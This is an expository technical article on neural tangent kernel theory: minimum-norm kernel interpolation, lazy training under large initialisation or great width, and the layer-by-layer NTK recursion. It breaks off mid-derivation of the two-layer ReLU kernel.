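# The neural tangent kernel interpolator: what networks learn in the large-initialisation limit

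## Kernels, minimum-norm interpolation and tangent features

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures, for a very wide neural network, how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on the other. A neural network computes an output f(x; w) from an input x and its weights w, a long list of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers, called labels, on n examples. If the layers are very wide, or the initial weights are large relative to the task, the trained network comes close to a function that one can write down in advance. Among all functions that fit every label exactly, this function is closest to the one the network computed before training, using a distance defined by the kernel. If the network outputs zero everywhere before training, this function is the NTK interpolator.

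Fitting the training labels leaves much of what a network learns undetermined. Matching n labels puts n conditions on the weights, and modern networks usually have far more weights than examples, so infinitely many weight settings fit the data perfectly. These settings may give different predictions on any other input. The learner's inductive bias determines which one training returns, and in the simplest models we can compute this bias exactly.

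### Gradient flow on a linear model

Take the squared loss

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²,

where the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. Gradient flow is the idealisation with infinitesimally small steps, dw/dt = −∇L(w).

Suppose the model is linear, f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 5. Every weight vector on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it. The gradient of the loss is always parallel to (1, 2), so gradient flow from (0, 0) moves in that direction and stops at (1, 2), the point on the line nearest the origin. Gradient flow from (2, −1) stops at (3, 1). Both solutions fit the example, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

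Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, observe that for linear least squares each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can move the weights only in directions within the span of those inputs. That span contains exactly one minimiser of the loss, the one with the smallest norm. With a sufficiently small fixed step, the weights converge to this minimum-norm solution plus the component of the starting vector perpendicular to all the training inputs. Without a penalty, training leaves that component unchanged, so starting from zero ensures that it is absent. Adding a small penalty on ‖w‖² also removes it and makes the end point independent of the start, but the end point then differs from the minimum-norm solution by a distance that shrinks in proportion to the penalty.

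The argument above still holds if we replace x with a list of features φ(x), which can be any fixed nonlinear functions of the input, because the model f(x; w) = w·φ(x) is still linear in the weights. For example, φ(x) = (1, x, x², …) makes the model a polynomial. The features then affect the predictions only through the inner products φ(x)·φ(x′), and the function k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) is called a kernel.

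### Kernels and the spaces they define

A positive definite kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) for which Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 for every finite set of points xᵢ and all coefficients aᵢ. Informally, it measures how similar two inputs are. For any feature map φ, the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) is a positive definite kernel, because the double sum equals the squared length of Σᵢ aᵢφ(xᵢ).

Each such kernel has exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A Hilbert space is a vector space, here of functions, with an inner product ⟨f, g⟩ and no missing limits. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, build it from the kernel up: take all finite sums Σᵢ aᵢK(·, xᵢ), assign each the squared norm Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), and add the limits. The resulting space has the reproducing property

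f(x) = ⟨f, K(·, x)⟩,

so that evaluating a function at a point is the same as taking an inner product with the kernel centred there. It follows that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f − g‖ √K(x, x), and two functions close in norm are close at every single point. Mean-square distance offers no such guarantee. One can drag the value of a continuous function at a chosen point to any number at all with a spike so thin that the mean square hardly changes.

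For a kernel built from features, the RKHS norm of f is the length of the shortest weight vector w with f(x) = w·φ(x), so f has a small norm exactly when small weights can represent it. In other cases, the norm can be written directly in terms of the function's shape. The thesis *Make the most of what you have* (2025) works through the space of functions on [0, 1] with squared norm ∫(f² + f′²), which grows with both the height of a function and its slope. This space is an RKHS whose kernel has an explicit formula in hyperbolic cosines.

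A more general reading comes from the kernel's eigenfunctions. Fix a distribution for the inputs and consider the operation that averages a function against the kernel, sending f to the function whose value at x is the mean of K(x, x′)f(x′) over x′. An eigenfunction eᵢ is a function that this operation merely rescales, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the scaling factor. Mercer's theorem applies to a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs. It gives the expansion

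K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢ(x) eᵢ(x′),

with eigenfunctions that are orthogonal to one another and have mean square one. If f = Σᵢ cᵢeᵢ, summing over the eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues, then its squared norm, in the form used in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019), is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ.

The division by λᵢ gives eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues a large norm. The expansion amounts to a feature map with features √λᵢ eᵢ(x), so a small eigenvalue gives a small feature. To produce one unit of eᵢ, the model must multiply that feature by a weight of 1/√λᵢ, whose square is 1/λᵢ. *Divide and Conquer Kernel Ridge Regression* (2013) assigns this same squared norm to a single eigenfunction. A function whose coefficients shrink too slowly relative to the eigenvalues has infinite norm and lies outside the space.

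Kanagawa and colleagues illustrate this with a family of kernels for periodic functions on [0, 1]. The eigenfunctions are the constant, the sines and the cosines, and the waves with k cycles have eigenvalue k⁻²ˢ, where the whole number s is the order of the kernel. A wave with ten cycles has 100 times the squared norm of a one-cycle wave of the same height when s = 1, and 10,000 times when s = 2. The eigenvalue decay, or the rate at which the eigenvalues shrink, thus determines how smooth the functions in the space must be. Small eigenvalues go with rapid oscillation for many common kernels, but Mercer's theorem does not guarantee this. The eigenfunctions also depend on the chosen input distribution, although the kernel and its norm do not.

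### The smallest-norm interpolator

Kernel ridge regression fits data by trading accuracy against norm. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ρ‖f‖²

over the whole RKHS, where ρ > 0 is the ridge penalty. Write X for the list of training inputs, y for the vector of labels, K(X, X) for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) for the row of values between a new input x and the training inputs. The minimiser is

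f(x) = K(x, X)(K(X, X) + nρI)⁻¹y,

with I the identity matrix. As ρ shrinks, the fitting errors weigh ever more heavily relative to the norm, until in the limit exact fit becomes a hard constraint. If K(X, X) is invertible the solution tends to

f(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y.

Substituting the training inputs for x returns y, so this function interpolates: it reproduces every label, including any noise in the labels.

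The kernel interpolator f = Σⱼ aⱼK(·, xⱼ), with a = K(X, X)⁻¹y, is also the interpolator of smallest norm in the RKHS. To prove this, let g be any other interpolator in the space and set h = g − f, which is zero at every training input. By the reproducing property, ⟨f, h⟩ = Σⱼ aⱼh(xⱼ) = 0, so ‖g‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖h‖², which exceeds ‖f‖² unless h is zero. Finding the minimum-norm interpolator therefore requires solving only n linear equations, even when the space is infinite-dimensional. Gradient flow on a model w·φ(x), started from w = 0, converges to the same function, because it finds the shortest interpolating weight vector, which gives the interpolator of smallest RKHS norm.

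*Make the most of what you have* presents the choice as a form of Occam's razor, with the norm as the measure of complexity. How well that works depends on whether the kernel's idea of simplicity suits the problem. If the labels are exact values of some target function f* in the RKHS, the interpolator f satisfies

|f*(x) − f(x)|² ≤ [K(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x)] · ‖f*‖².

The bracket depends only on where the training inputs lie, and adding inputs never increases it. The other factor is the norm of the target, which can be very large for a function that looks simple but has substantial components along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

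With noisy labels the bound does not apply, and the result can be poor. The same thesis fits the ages of Nobel laureates in physics against the year of the prize, with a smooth bell-shaped kernel. With a penalty of 10⁻¹³, close to pure interpolation, the curve oscillates wildly. With a penalty of 1 it shows a fairly stable average age through the twentieth century and a rise since, and with 100 it is nearly flat. The example is one-dimensional and its kernel is unrelated to neural networks, so it proves nothing about the NTK, but it shows that the smallest norm among interpolators can be large.

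### Weight gradients as features

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the argument for linear models does not apply to it directly. It does apply to the network's first-order expansion around the initial weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The gradient here is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in w and still nonlinear in x. It is a feature model with φ(x) = ∇f(x; w₀), one feature for each weight, and each feature records how much the output at x responds to a small change in that weight. The inner product of these features,

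K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w)·∇f(x′; w),

is the tangent kernel at the weights w. The NTK proper is the fixed kernel that the tangent kernel at initialisation approaches as the layers widen without limit.

For a network with one hidden layer of m units the features are easy to list. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(bᵢ·x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the vectors bᵢ are the first-layer weights and the numbers aᵢ the output weights. Differentiating by aᵢ gives the feature σ(bᵢ·x)/√m, the output of a hidden unit. Differentiating by bᵢ gives aᵢσ′(bᵢ·x)x/√m. The tangent kernel is therefore

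K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ [σ(bᵢ·x)σ(bᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² σ′(bᵢ·x)σ′(bᵢ·x′) x·x′],

an average over the hidden units, in which the first term comes from training the output layer and the second from training the layer below.

In the linearised model, training changes the displacement w − w₀, which starts at zero, to fit the initial errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w₀). Gradient flow therefore produces the initial function plus the smallest-norm correction that fits these errors. Petersen and Zech track the weights instead of the displacement, so they obtain a kernel estimator plus a term left over from the initial weights, which is zero at every training input. The same kind of term caused the difference between the predictions 1 and 3 in the two-weight example.

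The tangent kernel also governs the full, nonlinear network. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the squared loss changes the output at any input x according to

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

with K taken at the current weights. This equation is exact. The difficulty is that the kernel moves as the weights move, and the approximation consists in holding it at its initial value.

Replacing the network with its first-order expansion around the initial weights w₀ is justified only if the network can fit its labels before the weights move far. If L bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the weights change, the error of the expansion is at most L‖w − w₀‖². Some networks may be unable to fit their labels this close to w₀. For example, a model with a single weight and output sin w, started at w = 0, has the linearisation w, which reaches the label 2 at w = 2, but sin w never exceeds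 1. Large initial weights and great width are two ways to keep the necessary movement small enough.

### From random networks to lazy training

The connection between wide networks and kernels predates the tangent kernel. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to Radford Neal's work in the 1990s on networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Such a network is a sum of many independent random functions, so by the central limit theorem it becomes a Gaussian process as the width grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with a kernel as the covariance. In Halverson's account, the result attracted little notice until the 2010s, when researchers extended it to deep, convolutional and attention-based networks. As Kanagawa and colleagues recount, George Kimeldorf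 and Grace Wahba had already shown in 1970 that the mean prediction of a Gaussian process conditioned on noisy data equals that of kernel ridge regression with the same kernel and a matching penalty. But a random network's covariance kernel describes the network before it is trained by gradient descent.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, for fully connected networks with a sufficiently smooth nonlinearity, the tangent kernel converges to a deterministic limit as the hidden layers widen and stays at that limit during training. With squared loss, the network's output then follows a linear differential equation, and the error shrinks fastest along the kernel's eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. The limiting kernel differs from Neal's covariance because it includes a contribution from training the lower layers.

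In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019), Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach traced the near-linear behaviour to scaling, and showed that models other than neural networks also exhibit it when their outputs are suitably scaled. They called this training "lazy" because the weights move so little. Halverson objects that in this regime the hidden layers keep essentially the representations they had at random initialisation, so the network learns no features of the data. He concludes that the regime cannot be the crux of deep learning.

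## How large initial weights make training linear

The larger a network's weights, the more its output responds to a small change in any one of them. With one hidden layer, the output depends on products of an output weight and a first-layer weight. If both weights are 1, raising their product by 1 requires doubling one of them, but if both are 100, adding 0.01 to one is enough. A network with large weights can therefore fit labels of ordinary size by changing its weights by a tiny fraction. The gradients of its output then hardly change, so the first-order expansion around the initial weights stays accurate throughout training.

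### A criterion for lazy training

The vector h(w) contains the network's outputs on the n training inputs, and training aims to make it equal the label vector y. The derivative Dh(w) is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of these outputs with respect to the weights. Its norm ‖Dh‖ is the most that the outputs can change per unit of weight movement, to first order. The norm of the second derivative, ‖D²h‖, bounds how fast Dh changes as the weights move.

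Chizat and colleagues compare two relative changes during one small gradient step of size η on the loss F(w) = ½‖h(w) − y‖². The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇F‖²/F, while Dh changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇F‖·‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the derivative changes, which happens when

‖∇F‖/F ≫ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖.

The gradient of the loss is Dhᵀ(h − y), and its length is roughly ‖Dh‖·‖h − y‖. Substituting this, and ignoring a factor of 2, gives the criterion

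κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

To remove the initial error, the weights must move a distance of about ‖h(w₀) − y‖/‖Dh‖, and each unit of distance changes the derivative by a fraction of up to ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. The product of these two quantities, κ, estimates the relative change in the derivative over training. If the model is linear in its weights, D²h is zero, so κ is zero too.

The estimate is optimistic when changing the weights has little effect on the outputs in the direction of the error, because the weights must then move further than ‖h(w₀) − y‖/‖Dh‖. It can also be pessimistic, since Chizat and colleagues note that training can be lazy even when κ is large.

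### Why the initial output must stay bounded

Now multiply the network's output by a factor α. Both derivatives gain a factor of α, but the first derivative appears squared, so

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖².

If h(w₀) = 0, the initial error is ‖y‖ at every scale, so κ falls as 1/α. The same decay holds if αh(w₀) stays bounded as α grows. But if h(w₀) is a fixed nonzero vector, the initial error eventually grows in proportion to α and cancels the factor 1/α. The limit of κ is then ‖h(w₀)‖·‖D²h(w₀)‖/‖Dh(w₀)‖², which does not depend on α. Scaling makes the outputs more sensitive to the weights, but it also increases the initial error proportionally, so the weights must move far to correct it.

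At fixed width, the large-scale limit therefore needs an initialisation whose output is zero, or at least stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues get zero output in two ways. In a symmetrised network, they pair hidden units that have the same incoming weights and opposite output weights, so each pair cancels exactly at the start. In a centred model, they subtract the initial function and train h(w) − h(w₀), which has the same derivative with respect to w. Setting all the weights to zero would also give zero output, but in a network with two or more layers and no biases the gradients would be zero too, so the weights would never change.

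*Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, includes a theorem that covers both paired and independent random initial units. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of m units, a smooth nonlinearity, Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and fixed output weights of ±1. With paired units, the gap between the trained network and its linearisation shrinks as 1/α, provided the number of trained weights, md, exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. With independent random units, the initial output grows with α, so increasing α cannot replace width, and the guarantee requires md to be large compared with n². These conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so a narrower network with a random start may still be lazy. Very wide networks can also reach the same regime without exact pairing, because random contributions to the output partly cancel as a network widens.

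### Scaling the weights instead of the output

For many networks, multiplying the initial weights has the same effect as multiplying the output. A network is homogeneous of degree D if

f(x; αw) = α^D f(x; w) for every α > 0.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(z, 0), so multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. In a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive factor α therefore multiplies the first layer's outputs by α, the second layer's by α², and the final output by α^D. (This D is unrelated to the derivative symbol in Dh.) Biases generally break this rule because a later layer's bias passes through fewer layers of weights.

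Differentiating the definition shows that the weight gradients grow by a factor of α^(D−1). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the tangent kernel, a product of two gradients, therefore grows by a factor of α^(2(D−1)). They also point out that scaling a homogeneous model's initial weights and scaling its output give equivalent training dynamics.

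A change of variables proves the equivalence. Start gradient flow at αw₀ and track the rescaled weights u = w/α, which start at w₀. By the chain rule they follow

du/dt = −(1/α²) ∇ᵤ L(α^D f(·; u)),

where L is the loss as a function of the network's outputs. Apart from the speed, this is gradient flow on the original network with its output multiplied by α^D. Any result about an output multiplier therefore applies to scaled weights with α^D in its place. With a zero-output start, the relative movement of the weights falls as α^(−D). Making the weights ten times larger reduces it about a hundredfold in a two-layer network and ten-thousandfold in a four-layer one, once the scale is large enough.

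### A model with two weights

A minimal example is the model f = u² − v², trained from u = v = α on a single data point with label 1. It is the one-dimensional case of a model that Woodworth and colleagues study in detail. The output is initially zero for every α, and the model is homogeneous of degree 2.

Gradient flow on ½(f − 1)² gives

du/dt = −2u(f − 1), dv/dt = 2v(f − 1).

The derivative of uv is u·dv/dt + v·du/dt, and here the two terms cancel. The product uv therefore keeps its initial value α² throughout training. The tangent kernel is the squared length of the gradient (2u, −2v), or 4(u² + v²). Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², it follows that

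K = 4√(f² + 4α⁴).

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) derives the same relation for the model with many inputs. As f rises from 0 to 1, the kernel rises from 8α² to 4√(1 + 4α⁴), a growth factor of

√(1 + 4α⁴) / (2α²).

For this model, the criterion is κ = 1 · 2/(8α²) = 1/(4α²), so the growth factor is √(1 + 4κ²). The table compares the end of training with the shortest movement that fits the label in the linearised model. That movement takes u to α + 1/(4α) and v to α − 1/(4α).

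| α | κ | Final u, v | Linearised u, v | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 10.025, 9.975 | 10.025, 9.975 | 1.00001 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.27, 0.79 | 1.25, 0.75 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 1.00, 0.01 | 2.60, −2.40 | 50 |

At α = 10, each weight moves by 0.25% and the kernel is effectively constant. At α = 0.1, u grows tenfold, v shrinks tenfold, and the linearised model gives the wrong final weights, 2.60 and −2.40. These weights fit the label exactly in the true model, but gradient flow cannot reach them because uv stays positive.

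Without v, the model is f = u², and its output no longer starts at zero. Training starts at u = α, where the output is α², and must bring u to 1. The kernel 4u² therefore shrinks from 4α² to 4, a factor of α², which is 100 at α = 10. The criterion, (α² − 1)/(2α²) for α above 1, tends to ½ as α grows.

Chizat and colleagues show the same contrast in a ReLU network with 20 hidden units. They trained it from a symmetrised initialisation on 15 points in the plane, labelled by a "teacher" network with three units. With a small initial variance, the units moved until they lined up with the teacher's three directions. The units barely moved and did not line up with those directions when the variance was large, although the network also reached nearly zero training loss.

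### What the theorems guarantee

Chizat and colleagues make the argument precise for the objective R(αh(w))/α², where R is the loss as a function of the outputs. Multiplying the output by α makes the tangent kernel α² times larger, so they divide by α² to keep the speed of training comparable across scales. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends the equivalent adjustment in experiments, a learning rate proportional to 1/α².

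Let w(t) be the weights under gradient flow, and let w̄(t) be the weights when gradient flow trains the linearised model h̄ instead. Both start at w₀. The basic theorem assumes that h(w₀) = 0, that Dh changes at a bounded rate near any given point, and that the gradient of R also changes at a bounded rate. Over any fixed training time T,

- the weights move by ‖w(t) − w₀‖ = O(1/α);
- the two sets of weights differ by ‖w(t) − w̄(t)‖ = O(1/α²);
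- the two outputs differ by ‖αh(w(t)) − αh̄(w̄(t))‖ = O(1/α).

Here O(1/α) means at most a constant times 1/α once α is large. The theorem does not require R to be convex or the network to have more weights than examples. Its weakness is that the constants can grow exponentially with T.

The squared loss allows a better bound. After a training time equivalent to K gradient steps, the output gap is at most K²κ times the initial error, provided the weights stay in a region where we can bound the derivatives. Here κ is computed from those bounds instead of the norms at w₀, and with this change the heuristic criterion bounds the true error. However, because of the K² factor, the bound after 100 steps is informative only if κ is well below 1/10,000.

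An interpolator is the end point of training, so describing it requires a bound that holds for all time. This takes two further assumptions. The first is that the model is over-parameterised, meaning that small weight movements at w₀ can change the n training outputs in every direction. Equivalently, the smallest singular value σ of Dh(w₀), which measures the weakest response in any output direction, is positive. The second is that R is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. The squared loss is strongly convex, but cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is not, because it flattens as the outputs grow. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions that keep wide networks lazy under classification and other more general losses.

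If both assumptions hold, h(w₀) = 0 and α is large enough, the training outputs converge exponentially fast to the minimiser of R. For the squared loss, this minimiser is the vector of labels. The O(1/α) bounds on the movement of the weights and on the output gap now hold for all t ≥ 0. The difference between w and w̄ is O(log α/α²), slightly larger than before.

Because their weights stay close, the network and its linearisation also agree closely on new inputs, which agreement on the training inputs alone would not guarantee. Chizat and colleagues show that the difference between the two models' outputs vanishes as α grows, uniformly over any set of inputs where the weight gradients are bounded and change at a bounded rate. The network therefore approaches the minimum-norm interpolator of its own tangent kernel at w₀. At finite width this kernel still depends on the random initial weights,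 so it need not equal the NTK.

If the network has too few effective weights to fit every label, a large scale can worsen even the training loss. Chizat and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to a local minimum near w₀ if R is strongly convex, the network's initial output is zero, and the rank of its derivative is constant near w₀. Better weights may exist further away. In a simulation where a 50-unit student network learned from a three-unit teacher on 100-dimensional inputs, training got stuck this way when the initial variance was large.

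### Why the bounds hold

The proof for a fixed training time T uses the fact that gradient flow lowers the objective at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. The objective starts at R(0)/α² and cannot fall below zero, so the integral of the squared speed over time is at most R(0)/α². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights travel a distance of at most √(T·R(0))/α in time T. Since Dh changes at a bounded rate as the weights move, the matrix DhDhᵀ of tangent-kernel values on the training inputs changes by only O(1/α).

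Let Δ(t) be the distance between the outputs of the network and those of the linearised model. It starts at zero. The difference between their kernels pushes the outputs apart at a rate of at most C₁/α, and any existing gap can widen at a rate of at most C₂Δ. Together,

dΔ/dt ≤ C₁/α + C₂Δ, so Δ(t) ≤ (C₁/(αC₂)) (e^(C₂t) − 1).

This produces the exponential constants. With the squared loss, a fixed kernel never widens the gap between the two outputs, because it drives both towards the same labels. The C₂ term therefore disappears, and the bound grows only as t²/α.

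The argument for all training time must avoid circular reasoning, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes step by step. The error shrinks quickly if the kernel stays well conditioned, the kernel stays well conditioned if the weights stay near w₀, and the weights stay near w₀ if the error shrinks quickly. The argument avoids this circularity by supposing that the weights eventually leave a small ball around w₀ and deriving a contradiction.

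Let L bound the rate at which Dh changes, and give the ball radius σ/(2L). Inside it, the smallest singular value of Dh cannot fall below σ/2. For the squared loss, the error is then at most ‖y‖e^(−σ²t/4). The speed of the weights is at most 2‖Dh(w₀)‖/α times the error, and integrating over all time bounds the total distance by

8‖Dh(w₀)‖ ‖y‖ / (ασ²).

Once α is large enough, this bound is less than the radius, so the weights never reach the edge of the ball. The bound is finite even for infinite training time because the error decays exponentially and the weights move more slowly as it shrinks.

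The threshold for α in the theorem of Chizat and colleagues is proportional to L‖Dh(w₀)‖‖y‖/σ³ for the squared loss. *Deep learning* gives the simpler sufficient condition

L‖y − h(w₀)‖ < σ²/4,

which resembles κ < ¼ with the weakest response σ in place of the strongest response ‖Dh‖. With a zero-output start and a multiplier α, the condition becomes α > 4L‖y‖/σ². In both versions, a network that responds very weakly in some output direction needs a very large scale before the guarantee applies.

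Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give a shorter argument that interpolating weights exist near w₀. They take the shortest movement of the weights that fits the labels in the linearised model, then look for a correction that removes the error left by curvature. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a correction exists if L times the length of the movement is at most σ/4. The argument does not show where gradient flow goes. In the two-weight model at α = 0.1, for example, interpolating weights exist at the linearised solution, but training ends elsewhere.

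### Do growing activations make the limit artificial?

Multiplying every weight by α multiplies the activations, the outputs of the hidden units, by α in the first layer, α² in the second, and so on, so they grow without bound as α increases. In a symmetrised network, the initial output is zero only because very large terms cancel. The limit may therefore seem to describe a network that nobody would build.

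The growth depends on where one puts the factor. Suppose a homogeneous network starts with weights of ordinary size and only its final output is multiplied by α^D. By the change of variables above, it passes through the same functions during training, at a different speed, but its hidden activations start at ordinary size and hardly change on the training inputs. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) uses an output multiplier of this kind for deep networks. The gradient of the underlying network does not depend on the multiplier, so the weight movement needed to fit the data falls as 1/α. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) illustrates the effect with a network trained at α = 30, whose loss falls while its weights move negligibly.

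Near-linear training does not require a very large multiplier either, because only the scale relative to the labels matters. If the label in the two-weight model is Y instead of 1, the criterion becomes κ = |Y|/(4α²). Starting at α = 1 with the label 0.01 therefore produces the same kernel growth as starting at α = 10 with the label 1. Weights of ordinary size count as large if the output needs to change by a small enough amount.

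The objection is stronger against the claim that networks in ordinary use are lazy. A standard image classifier has an output multiplier of 1, and when Chizat and colleagues raised the multiplier in networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, accuracy dropped.

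## How width fixes the kernel

Great width can make training nearly linear even if the weights start at ordinary size and the output has no extra multiplier. A wide network's output sums over many hidden units, so a tiny change in every unit can add up to a large change in the output. The tangent kernel is an average over the same units, so it hardly changes when each unit hardly changes. At great width, the kernel's initial value also no longer depends on the random draw of the weights.

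### Many units, each moving a little

For the network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ(bᵢ·x), with independent random weights of ordinary size, the tangent kernel is an average of m terms kᵢ(x, x′), one for each hidden unit. Each term depends only on its unit's weights aᵢ and bᵢ.

At initialisation, the terms kᵢ are independent draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, their average approaches the expected value, the NTK, and the typical deviation shrinks as 1/√m. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, notes that pairing units so that the initial output is zero halves the number of independent terms, because both members of a pair contribute the same kᵢ.

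During training, gradient flow changes each output weight at the rate

daᵢ/dt = −(1/√m) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) σ(bᵢ·xⱼ),

and the rate for bᵢ has the same factor 1/√m. If the errors decay exponentially, each unit moves a total distance of order 1/√m. The output still changes by an amount of order one, because all the units move to reduce the same errors. Their m contributions, each of size (1/√m)·(1/√m), add up instead of cancelling. Each kᵢ meanwhile changes by only about 1/√m, and so does the average.

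The weight vector as a whole moves a distance of order one, while its initial length is of order √m. The second derivative of the output has a norm of order 1/√m, because each term in the sum involves only one unit. The linearisation error is at most half this norm times the squared distance, so it also shrinks as 1/√m.

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) used the small movement of individual units to explain why training succeeds. They proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer reaches zero squared loss if no two inputs are parallel, and that every weight vector stays close to its initial value throughout training.

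### Why 1/√m is a large initialisation

The result is different if the output factor is 1/m instead of 1/√m. Suppose m = 10,000 and the output must rise by 1. With the factor 1/√m = 0.01, the sum Σᵢ aᵢσ(bᵢ·x) must rise by 100, or 0.01 per unit. With the factor 1/m, it must rise by 10,000, or 1 per unit. Each unit then has to change by an amount comparable to its own size, however many units there are.

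The gradients also shrink as 1/m, so training must run m times faster to take a comparable time. As the width grows, the network approaches the mean-field limit, in which a probability distribution over the weights (a, b) of a single unit describes the whole network. A partial differential equation governs how this distribution changes. The tangent kernel, rescaled to match the faster training, is an average over the current distribution, so it changes as the units do. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) shows that the number of units needed for this description to be accurate depends on how regular the data are and not on the input dimension. It also recovers kernel ridge regression as a special limit of the mean-field equations.

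Since 1/√m = √m · (1/m), the usual network is a mean-field network with its output multiplied by √m. In this sense 1/√m is a large initialisation, and it becomes larger as the network widens. For a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the output by √m has the same effect as making every weight m^(1/4) times larger, which is a factor of 10 at m = 10,000. The initial output is still only of order one because its random terms mostly cancel. The same units could produce an output of order √m if their contributions all had the same sign.

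Chizat and colleagues express the contrast through the criterion κ for lazy training. If the output factor is α(m) and the random contribution of each unit has mean zero, the expected value of κ is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)).

Both terms vanish as the network widens if α(m) = 1/√m, but the second term stays at 1 if α(m) = 1/m. Any factor that shrinks more slowly than 1/m, such as m^(−3/4), therefore makes training lazy in the limit.

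### The recursion for deep networks

Jacot and colleagues derived the NTK of a deep network one layer at a time. In their networks all weights and biases start as standard Gaussian variables, each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of its inputs, and a constant β multiplies the biases. The recursion starts from

Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = x·x′/d + β² and Θ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′).

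Each further layer gives

Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ(g(x))σ(g(x′))] + β²,

Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ′(g(x))σ′(g(x′))],

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = Θ⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′),

where g is a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance Σ⁽ˡ⁾. The function Σ⁽ˡ⁾ is the covariance of the outputs of a random network with l layers of weights, and Θ⁽ˡ⁾ is the NTK of that network. The factor Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ measures how far the slopes of the nonlinearity agree at the two inputs.

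One term of Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ comes from the last layer's weights and bias, and the other comes from the layers below. The gradient for a last-layer weight is the activation it multiplies, divided by √m. The products of these gradients at the two inputs, summed over the weights, converge to Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ once the bias adds β². A weight in a lower layer affects the output through the units of the last hidden layer, and the chain rule multiplies its effect through unit i by aᵢσ′/√m. The products of each unit's factors at the two inputs, summed over the units, converge to Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, which multiplies the kernel Θ⁽ˡ⁾ of the layers below. Products involving two different units vanish in the limit.

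If only the last layer were trained, the kernel would be Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ alone. The lower layers therefore also contribute to learning at infinite width, even though the change in each hidden activation shrinks to zero. Jacot and colleagues attribute this to the combined effect of many small changes. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights and biases, but not on the labels.

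### The two-layer ReLU kernel

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and inputs of length one, the recursion has a closed form. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the hidden activations by √2, which preserves the average squared length of the signal from layer to layer. It also omits the division by d in the first layer, so Θ⁽¹⁾ = x·x′ = cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

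A random unit is active on both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π). The slope of a ReLU is 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere, so after the factor of 2 from the normalisation,

Σ̇ = (π − θ)/π.

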